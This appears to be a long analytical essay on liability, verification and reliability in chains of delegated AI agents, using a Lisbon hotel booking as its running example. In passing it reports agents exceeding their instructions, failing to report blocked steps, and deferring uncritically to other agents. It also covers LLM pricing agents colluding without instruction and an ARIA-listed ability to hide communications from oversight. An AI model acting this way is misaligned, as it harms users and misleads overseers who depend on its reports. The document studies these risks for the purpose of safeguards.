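A New York enforcement attorney argued in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Providers can test their agents, correct faults and spread the cost of rare failures over many customers. If they don't pay for mistakes, they have less reason to prevent them. The attorney also warned that a provider's terms of service might not fully protect it and that consumers could try product-liability claims (Hill, *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*, 2026).

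However, product liability may not cover a hotel bill. American courts often reject such claims when a defective product has caused only financial loss, without injury or damage to other property. The EU's new product-liability rules cover software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but they also compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a bad purchase. A claim for breach of contract or of an agent's duties would fit the $1,150 booking better.

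Providers can also object that many mistakes begin with an incomplete instruction. In the first Mondaq analysis, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger would say the request obviously included a usable connection. The provider could answer that some passengers accept tight connections to save money. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that at least one large AI company's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes by its AI. If B built its service on that company's model, B might have to pay A for the model's error without being able to recover anything from the company.

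Merchants already pay for many disputed purchases through chargebacks, in which a card issuer returns the customer's money and takes it back from the merchant's side. Chargebacks are quick and cheap for the customer, and they give hotels a reason to state their cancellation terms in a form agents can read. A hotel may also be able to resell a cancelled room. But when C ignores clear terms, a chargeback puts the loss on the only company that did what it promised. Mondaq adds that merchants with many chargebacks may face penalties or lose card processing, and that only large merchants are likely to have the bargaining power to pass the loss to the agent's provider by contract.

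The remaining proposal is that each company should compensate the one above it in the chain for the loss, then recover the money from the one below. Tomašev and colleagues recommend this for AI agents because, when A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A has no contract with C. B would be liable to A under their agreement, even if C was at fault, and would seek compensation from C. This is close to the law of subagents, and it gives each company a financial reason to choose its subcontractors carefully.

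For consumers, this last arrangement seems the fairest of the four, provided A's provider must refund the user before arguing with B. The user then has one company to complain to, and that company is in a much better position than the user to bargain with B. If the agents followed clear instructions, the user should still pay, even if the trip is disappointing.

### Liability firebreaks

In a long chain, recovering money one contract at a time can take years, and each company may dispute its share. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose liability firebreaks, points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the user for new authority. An agent that accepts liability in effect insures the user against the failure of any sub-agent.

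Suppose the firebreak is at A. Before A hires B, A's provider can promise to refund the user for any mistake by B, C, D or E. The provider could still recover the money from B later, as an insurer might. If the provider won't make that promise, A has to tell the user that it wants to hire B and wait for an answer. B could face the same choice before making a non-refundable payment, since the researchers recommend stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions.

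The cost of the first option depends on how often bookings fail. If 2 percent of trips lead to a loss of $1,150, full cover costs an average of $23 per trip, which A would presumably add to its fee. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury good, with poorer users taking the cheaper and riskier service. They suggest a minimum level of reliability for everyone and mandatory checks for some tasks, such as financial transactions.

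Stopping to ask takes A almost no effort but may leave the user worse off. Suppose A asks, "May B hire a hotel specialist called C?" The user has no evidence about C and probably clicks yes. A can then argue that the user accepted the risk. Tomašev and colleagues warn against what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person with little control over a system is there mainly to absorb the blame. A firebreak could put the user in that position if a single click transferred the whole loss to them. It would be fairer if A told the user what could go wrong, what it might cost and who would pay, and if the user could refuse without losing the entire trip.

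### RAILS and proof of fault

Even if A refunds the user, A and B may disagree about who caused the mistake. B may have left out the word "refundable" when it wrote to C, or C may have received the full instruction and misread the hotel's terms. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a protocol for settling such disputes. It calls the process clearing and distinguishes it from payment and authorisation, because a valid payment to an honest hotel can still be for the wrong room.

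1. Before the work starts, the parties sign a record of the task, the conditions for success and the evidence they will accept.
2. After the work, agents and outside systems submit evidence, such as messages, receipts and cancellation terms.
3. Several checkers examine it. They may be ordinary programs, language models or people.
4. The protocol combines their verdicts into a decision about performance, rule-breaking, fault and the size of the loss.
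5. The decision triggers an action, such as releasing a fee or taking collateral, and becomes final after a period for appeals.

The protocol ranks evidence by its source. An agent's unsigned account of its own work is the weakest, followed by a signed one. A third-party witness and a receipt from a disinterested outside system both rank higher, but neither outranks the other. A statement from protected hardware ranks above both, and a cryptographic proof ranks highest. The parties set a minimum rank, and a checker that relied on anything below it loses its vote.

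In the Lisbon case, C's signed message that the room was refundable would not count if the parties required a receipt from a disinterested system. The hotel's confirmation might not count either, because the hotel wants to keep the $1,150. A record from an independent booking platform would be better. If every handover had a signed record, a checker could compare the instruction B received with the one it gave C and find where "refundable" disappeared.

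RAILS can therefore organise the evidence about a sub-delegated task, but it has no general rule for dividing the loss. It produces its fault record by applying configurable rules to the checkers' verdicts. If B wrote an ambiguous instruction and C failed to ask what it meant, the companies would still need to decide in advance whether to split the $1,150 equally, charge it all to B or use some other rule.

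The protocol's central guarantee is that no significant payment will be based on evidence below the agreed minimum. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that this follows from the definitions and that checkers can still reach the wrong conclusion from acceptable evidence. If nobody can resolve a dispute, RAILS marks the task "unverifiable" and closes it without a decision. Complaints about a noisy room could easily end this way. The protocol's claim to neutrality also calls for some caution, since its default first check is a reliability score developed by Evolutionairy AI, where both researchers work.

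### When a company cannot pay or disappears

A right to compensation is worth little against a company with no money, even if every company in the Lisbon chain has promised to pay the one above it.

| Company that cannot pay | Who is left with the $1,150 loss |
|---|---|
| C | B, which chose C |
| B | A, unless it can recover something from B's remaining assets |
| A | The user, even if B and C have plenty of money |

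The table assumes that the other companies pay. If B is insolvent, its liquidator may be able to collect the money from C, but A would have to share it with B's other creditors. If A is insolvent, the user would likewise have to share any money collected with A's other creditors, and may have no contract with B or C.

Making A liable for failures by B or C protects the user, but it makes A's solvency even more important. If a faulty update caused 1,000 non-refundable bookings in one day and all the travellers later cancelled, A would owe $1.15 million, while the travellers would have paid only $23,000 for cover, at $23 a trip. A would need reserves or outside insurance, much as European package organisers must hold security against insolvency.

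A similar problem arises when a company cannot be traced. Suppose C took a deposit under a false name and vanished. Under the firebreak, A still refunds the user and tries to recover the money from B. B cannot recover it from C, so B bears the loss. This seems right, because B hired C and could have checked its identity before sending it any money. If B has vanished too, A bears the loss.

RAILS deals with this partly by requiring collateral before work begins, which helps even if C later disappears. The amount rises in steps from nothing for routine tasks to full cover for the riskiest, based on factors including the money at stake, how ambiguous the task is and whether anyone can undo it. If C had to deposit 20 percent of the $1,150 hotel price, the deposit would cover $230, and RAILS would offer no way to recover the other $920 unless another company was also liable. Full collateral would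 cover the whole loss but tie up $1,150 for every such booking, possibly for months.

### Court decisions and the AI AGENT Act

Courts have decided very few cases about losses caused by AI agents. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. CPI reports that AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, similarly prevents a company that built, altered or used an AI system from defending itself by blaming the AI. The Air Canada case involved one company's chatbot on its own website, so it offers little help in dividing a loss between A, B and C.

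The best-known case about shopping agents concerns access rather than losses. On 9 March 2026, a federal court ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop using its agent in password-protected parts of Amazon's site. According to the presentation *Delegating to Machines*, the court found that the user's consent was not enough if Amazon had forbidden the agent. Perplexity appealed the next day. If the ruling stands, large merchants could refuse an agent until its provider agreed to cover mistaken purchases, though a small Lisbon hotel would have much less bargaining power.

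Most official activity since the summer has concerned agents that hack other companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating possible harm to consumers, and Florida and California have taken action involving OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which two senators announced in October, would make operators and developers liable for hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Neither the government actions nor the bill would obviously help a traveller left with a non-refundable room.

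*AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner (Warner, 2026), is more relevant to the Lisbon trip. It would require large online platforms to admit users' chosen agents. Those agents would have to register with the FTC, follow the user's directions, act with reasonable care and not benefit themselves at the user's expense. An agent could not pass the user's authority to another company's agent without the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization". The second agent would then have the same duties as the first, and no contract or consent from the user could waive those duties.

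Under the draft, A would need the user's permission to hire B, and B would need the same permission to hire C. This comes close to the old maxim that a delegate may not delegate. The user would at least learn who was in the chain, but might also have to approve companies they know nothing about. The rule would not cover some bookings, such as one made on the Lisbon hotel's own website, because the draft applies to agents that deal with platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers.

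Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, points out that such duties work only if agents can understand a consumer's interests and consumers can understand what their agents do. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, thinks neither condition has been met yet. Enforcement would be difficult without both, because someone has to show that C chose the $1,150 room for its own benefit or against the user's reasonable expectations.

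Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not determine when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should divide the loss when an agent acts without authority. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and appears not to have advanced since. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a senator will have to reintroduce it.

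## Whether sound agents add up to a sound system

A refund comes only after the trip has gone wrong. A user about to spend $3,000, or any company that insures A, would rather know beforehand that the chain will work. They want assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system will behave acceptably.

Testing provides part of the evidence. If C makes 100 practice bookings without a mistake, B learns how C handled those bookings on that day. A certificate is an outside body's statement that C met a published standard when examined. Insurance pays the user if the room is wrong, but it doesn't get them the right room. An insurer may require tests before selling a policy, but a user could also buy full cover for a chain that nobody has reason to trust.

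Assurance also needs an argument that leads from the evidence to the conclusion. For the Lisbon trip, a tempting one is:

1. Each of the five agents has passed its tests.
2. Each handover carries proper authority.
3. Therefore, the chain is safe.

Some properties carry over from the parts to the whole. For example, separate spending caps that add up to $3,000 keep the whole trip within budget if the wallet enforces them. But no comparable rule guarantees that five reliable agents will produce a reliable trip. Proper authority doesn't guarantee it either, since C had proper authority when it paid $1,190 for a room worth $800.

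### Five agents at 98 percent

Suppose each agent does its part correctly 98 percent of the time, and the trip succeeds only if all of them do. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of success is

```
Five agents:     0.98^5   = 0.904
Twenty agents:   0.98^20  = 0.668
```

About one trip in ten fails with five agents, and one in three with twenty. For a chain of twenty to succeed 99 percent of the time, each agent would have to be right 99.95 percent of the time.

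Passing a test may not establish even 98 percent reliability. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 100 practice bookings without a mistake are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes that each agent loses 3 percent of a user's intent, which gives a loss of 14.1 percent after five agents and 26.3 percent after ten. Both totals are calculated, so they are only as accurate as the assumed 3 percent.

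*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the formula's other assumptions: every agent is equally likely to make a mistake, the mistakes are independent, and the result is right only if every agent was right. If later agents can correct earlier mistakes, the formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. For example, B could correct one of C's mistakes by reading the hotel's cancellation terms before paying.

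Measurements of how much information agents lose vary with the job. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote briefs that each contained twelve facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines, and had six agents in a row rewrite them. Each agent saw only the previous version. With a strong model, at least 97.3 percent of the facts survived on average in every message format. All of them survived when the agents wrote ordinary prose and were told to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. With a very small model, between 61 and 82 percent survived. "Quiet and refundable" should therefore reach C intact if A and B run on strong models and only have to pass it on.

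Agents that have to change what they receive do worse. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields. The models were asked to make pairs of edits that cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again, so a perfect model would end with the original document. After 20 edits, three leading models from the spring of 2026 had corrupted a quarter of the content on average.

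Even so, the damage built up more slowly than the formula predicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 percent after the first two edits. If each later pair of edits had done equal damage, it would have finished at about 72 percent, but it finished at 81 percent. For Claude 4.6 Opus, the same calculation gives 55 percent, but it scored 73 percent. The most fragile parts of a document may break early, leaving less for later edits to damage.

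Agents can also fail to report that something went wrong. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a model that sends a second model to the World Bank's website for figures on economic growth. The site's rules for automated visitors stop the second model from opening the page, and unless it reports this, the first model does not find out. If an airline's site blocked D in the same way, B might conclude that the airline had no flights to Lisbon. Knowledge gained from experience is also hard to pass on. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), all six models tested lost something when one agent had to pass on knowledge it had worked out for itself. B's knowledge of which hotels actually pay refunds would be of this kind.

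Records of agents' runs suggest that such misunderstandings are common. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) draws on 1,642 recorded runs from seven systems for building teams of agents. In one system, MetaGPT, 63.2 percent of runs contained a failure between agents, as opposed to a failure by a single agent. MetaGPT runs typically had four handovers, so if the failures were independent, each handover went wrong about 22 percent of the time. The 22 percent figure overstates the practical loss, because an agent that misunderstands its job usually still returns something usable.

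Later agents are poor at catching plausible mistakes. Zeng replaced a person's name halfway along chains built from the small model, and the wrong name survived three more handovers in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message contradicted the name, so even a highly capable agent would have had no reason to doubt it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and found that agents in chains adopted it one after another.

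An agent that notices something odd may still not report it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large difference in rank can stop a junior crew member from questioning the captain. A model trained to be agreeable might similarly book a non-refundable room without questioning another agent's request for one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that at least one agent in the chain check the work against an independent source, which for a hotel booking would be the hotel.

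Adding agents can still improve the result on some tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using 2025 models and giving both the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1 percent, compared with 34.9 percent for a single agent. On a planning task in Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8 percent of the time and the teams 17.0 to 34.6 percent. The financial research could be done in parallel, while the Minecraft steps depended on one another.

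The Lisbon trip contains both sorts of work. C and D can search at the same time, but E has to wait for a flight number and an address. Even a single agent tends to become less accurate as a job gets longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this trade-off and calculates how long a job must be before splitting it is worthwhile, despite the loss at every handover.

Kim and colleagues report that teams without a coordinator amplify errors 17.2 times, but this figure measures the extra work that coordination failures cause in the agents' records. Measured by failed tasks, the increase for teams was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

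### A checker with the same blind spots

B can reduce the failure rate by checking C's work. Suppose C gets 2 percent of bookings wrong and B's checker misses 10 percent of those errors, so 0.2 percent of all bookings are wrong and undetected. If the checker runs on C's model, it may miss 60 percent of the errors, which would raise that figure to 1.2 percent.

```
Different mistakes:   2% × 10%  = 0.2%  of bookings wrong
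Shared mistakes:      2% × 60%  = 1.2%  of bookings wrong
```

Out of 10,000 bookings, 20 wrong ones get through in the first case and 120 in the second. The checker may have tested equally well in both cases. But if C and the checker both read "free cancellation, conditions apply" as refundable, the checker will approve the bookings that C gets wrong. A second checker that misread the phrase the same way would not help.

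When agents each do a different part of the job, however, shared mistakes make the chain more reliable. If five agents each fail on 2 percent of trips, the chain succeeds about 90 percent of the time when their failures are independent, and 98 percent of the time when they all fail on the same trips. Using similar models for C and D is therefore less of a problem when they do separate tasks than when one checks the other.

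Researchers disagree about how similar different models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same basic design agreed more often, but so did more accurate models in general. On this evidence, B gains something by choosing a checker from another company, although the gain may shrink as models improve.

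*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) is less encouraging. It measured shared errors among models that judge which of two answers is better, and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. In up to 28 percent of its comparisons between systems, one system won by a statistically significant margin when each judge's vote was counted as independent, but not after correcting for shared errors. The two studies used different tasks, and models may resemble one another more in their judgements than in their factual mistakes.

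Choosing a different kind of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built to grade work against a list of criteria. The language models made nearly all the confident errors that one of these graders made, even when allowed to reason at greater length. An ordinary program that compares the dates on the ticket with those on the hotel confirmation is a safer second check, though it cannot judge whether a room is quiet.

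A shared fault, such as a faulty update that spoils 1,000 bookings in a day, also changes the risk for whoever pays. If 2 percent of trips fail independently, an insurer that covers 1,000 trips a day pays for about 20 of them each day. If all 1,000 fail together on one day in fifty, the average is the same, but the insurer needs enough money to pay for all 1,000 at once.

### Harms with no faulty agent

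Some failures would remain even if every agent did its job perfectly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2025, distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, agents with compatible aims get in one another's way. In conflict, agents with opposing aims fight and leave everyone worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate against the interests of others.

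Sellers can collude on price without an agreement. Suppose two Lisbon hotels would charge $700 for five nights if they competed, and each uses an AI agent to set its prices. Each agent learns that the other matches every price cut within minutes, so cutting wins no extra guests, and both settle at $850. C then compares all the rooms honestly and books the cheapest. The user pays $150 more than they would if the hotels competed, although nobody in the chain has done anything wrong and the logs of all five agents contain no sign of wrongdoing.

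Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) by letting language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models soon set prices above the competitive level, without any instruction to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices rose. A real market has more sellers, and new hotels can undercut the old ones, so the effect in Lisbon could be much weaker.

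Reasonable precautions can make cancellations cascade, even when each agent serves its own client well. For example, 400 travellers might want rooms in Lisbon on a holiday weekend, when the city has 1,000 refundable rooms. Each traveller's agent reserves three rooms to keep its options open, since the hotels charge nothing until arrival. The first 334 travellers take every room, and the other 66 find the city full. Just before the cancellation deadline, the agents give up 666 rooms at once. The hotels cut their prices, and agents that had kept a room at the old price cancel it and book again.

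Few people book through agents yet, so a cascade of this size is still hypothetical in travel, but financial markets have had the equivalent. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down sharply, and they mostly recovered within about half an hour. Exchanges can pause trading when prices move too fast, but no one clearly has the power to pause hotel bookings across a city.

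Private details can add up in a similar way. One agent gives an insurer a postcode and date of birth to get a quote, another gives an airline the travel dates, and a third tells a hotel that the whole family is coming. Each company has a good reason to ask. But anyone who obtained all three answers would know that a particular house will be empty for five nights. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth alone were probably enough to identify 87 percent of Americans.

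Attenuation offers little protection here, because every request stays within the limits it sets. A record of everything the agents had revealed would help, but it would also be a target for theft.

### Why an open market is hard to test

A company that builds five agents for its own use can test them together. In an open market, A might choose among 20 travel agents, each of which can hire any of 50 hotel agents, 50 flight agents and 20 car agents. The number of possible chains is

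20 × 50 × 50 × 20 = 1,000,000

At one minute per chain, testing every chain once would take almost two years. Testing only pairs of agents that might deal with each other directly would take about 2,400 tests, but it would miss some failures. For example, D might leave out the airport terminal, B might guess it, and E might then send the car to the wrong terminal. B could still have passed its separate tests with D and E.

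The results also go out of date. If the operators of these 140 agents each changed their model once a month, there would be between four and five changes a day across the market, and a change to one hotel agent would affect 20,000 chains. Otsuka and colleagues add that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so even an unchanged agent may behave differently after its test.

A tester could get a fair estimate of the average failure rate by sampling the chains that people use most. But the tester would learn little from that sample about an unusual chain that A put together a minute ago because its regular hotel agent was offline.

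### NIST's project on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on part of the problem through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. In a draft concept paper from February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would cover how to identify an agent, limit its access, link it to a user, log its actions and track where its data came from. They also asked how to decide whether information becomes more sensitive when an agent combines it, as in the example of the empty house.

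But the initial project was to cover agents inside organisations, where the owner has more control over them. It left out "external agents from untrusted sources" and mentioned public-facing and individual agents only as a possible later step. In the Lisbon chain, B is external to A, and C is external to B. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the paper in April and judged that it gave a direction but no guidance on how to build anything.

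NIST has since widened its plans. The paper drew more than 600 responses, and on 27 October Booth and three co-authors published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Its ten principles cover consumer as well as business uses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles.

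The project is still at an early stage. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on 10 November, Galluzzo (2026) described it as a planned demonstration project. NCCoE was still asking for comments that month on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) NIST intends to run demonstrations in business and consumer settings and then publish a practice guide with working examples.

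Consumer agents will probably be the harder case. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an earlier post in the same series, points out that a business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. If the customer has shared a password with the agent, the business may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. As Luitel notes, the AI AGENT Act would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority to an agent, so Congress could make this work more urgent.

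Even complete success would support only the argument's second premise, that each handover carries proper authority. Two hotels' pricing agents could follow all ten principles and still settle on a price of $850.

### ARIA's Arena

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a more ambitious aim, which does not depend on every agent being sound. Its *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis of a programme with nearly £50 million, separates three things that agents need: goals that match the user's, enough intelligence for the job, and the ability to coordinate with others who may be hostile. ARIA concentrates on coordination and believes it can make progress even with stupid or misaligned agents.

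The programme plans tools that would let an agent turn a user's wishes into a security policy, negotiate a shared policy with other agents, choose a protocol that enforces it, and report back in a form the user can check. One proposed use is verifiable forgetting, where D could prove that it had deleted the traveller's passport number after buying the ticket. Neither a spending cap nor a signed receipt can show that.

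Some of the techniques could help or harm users. ARIA's list of new abilities that agents might use includes hiding the true nature of a communication from oversight. That could protect a traveller's privacy, but it could also help two pricing agents collude on a price.

ARIA plans to test this in an Arena, a physical site where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading, making payments and selling real products. Some teams will try to run successful businesses, and others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme page. This is closer to a test of a whole market than anything NIST has proposed. It could reveal collusion or a cascade, which testers cannot find by examining agents one at a time.

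ARIA originally planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects to open it in early 2027. An initial specification is already available. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for Proposals* (2026), which closed in March, offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million and planned for four to six teams for tools, three research centres and four to twelve other research teams. ARIA is still accepting applications for further funding on a rolling basis. In *Scaling Trust FAQs Webinar 1*, ARIA said it expected the technology to be at level 3 to 5 on the usual nine-point readiness scale and wanted to bring it to level 7, roughly a prototype that works in real conditions.

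### Four strategies and their costs

A provider that wants to offer the Lisbon trip before these projects finish has several options, which it can combine.

| Strategy | Main benefit | Main cost | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed group of vetted agents | Few enough chains to test them all | Less choice, and dependence on whoever runs the group | Members may share a model |
| Open market with shared protocols | More suppliers and competition | Constant checking of strangers | Most chains go untested |
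| Limit on chain length | Fewer handovers to lose information | Less use of specialists | One agent can still hire many others |
| Tests of whole simulated markets | Can reveal collusion and cascades | Expensive to build and keep current | Real sellers may behave differently |

A closed group makes testing manageable. One travel agent, three hotel agents, three flight agents and two car agents can form 18 different chains. At one minute per test, a provider could test each chain 100 times in 30 hours, and repeat the tests after every update. It could also require members to announce updates in advance, which participants in an open market have no duty to do.

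This limits the user's choice. If none of the three hotel agents covers a good family-run hotel, the user won't hear of it. A platform that admits the agents can also set fees and see every transaction, and ARIA's thesis warns against routing all dealings between agents through such platforms. A small group of agents could also keep prices up more easily than a large group of strangers.

Economists explain the existence of firms partly by the cost of dealing with outsiders, and Tomašev and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agents. If checking a stranger costs $30 and its hotel is only $20 cheaper, A should stay with an agent it knows. Shared protocols can lower the cost of checking by giving every agent the same format for identity, permission and evidence, which makes C's claims easier to read but no more likely to be true. In November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic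 Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were working together on such protocols.

Limiting the length of a chain is easy, since a token can carry the limit. But Prakash's protocol allows three handovers by default, which would permit the whole Lisbon chain, and a limit on depth does not stop B from hiring 100 hotel agents at the same level. A stricter limit would make B do the specialists' work itself. Based on the experiments by Kim and colleagues, that might help when steps depend on one another but hurt when searches can run in parallel.

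Simulated markets have revealed weaknesses that would not show up when one agent works alone, such as the agents' strong preference for the first offer in Microsoft's experiment. But the results depend on how the sellers are simulated. Simulated hotels that follow simple rules will not invent new frauds, and hotels run by the same model as the buyers may be easier or harder to bargain with than real ones.

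For a $3,000 trip today, a small closed group with a direct check at the hotel seems best, because the sum is large enough to matter and travellers need only a few good rooms to choose from. An open market makes more sense for small purchases that a user can return. Neither arrangement protects the user from hotels that keep prices high or agents that all cancel at once. A large platform's operator could look for those patterns in its own bookings, if it is willing to publish results that may embarrass the hotels that pay it.
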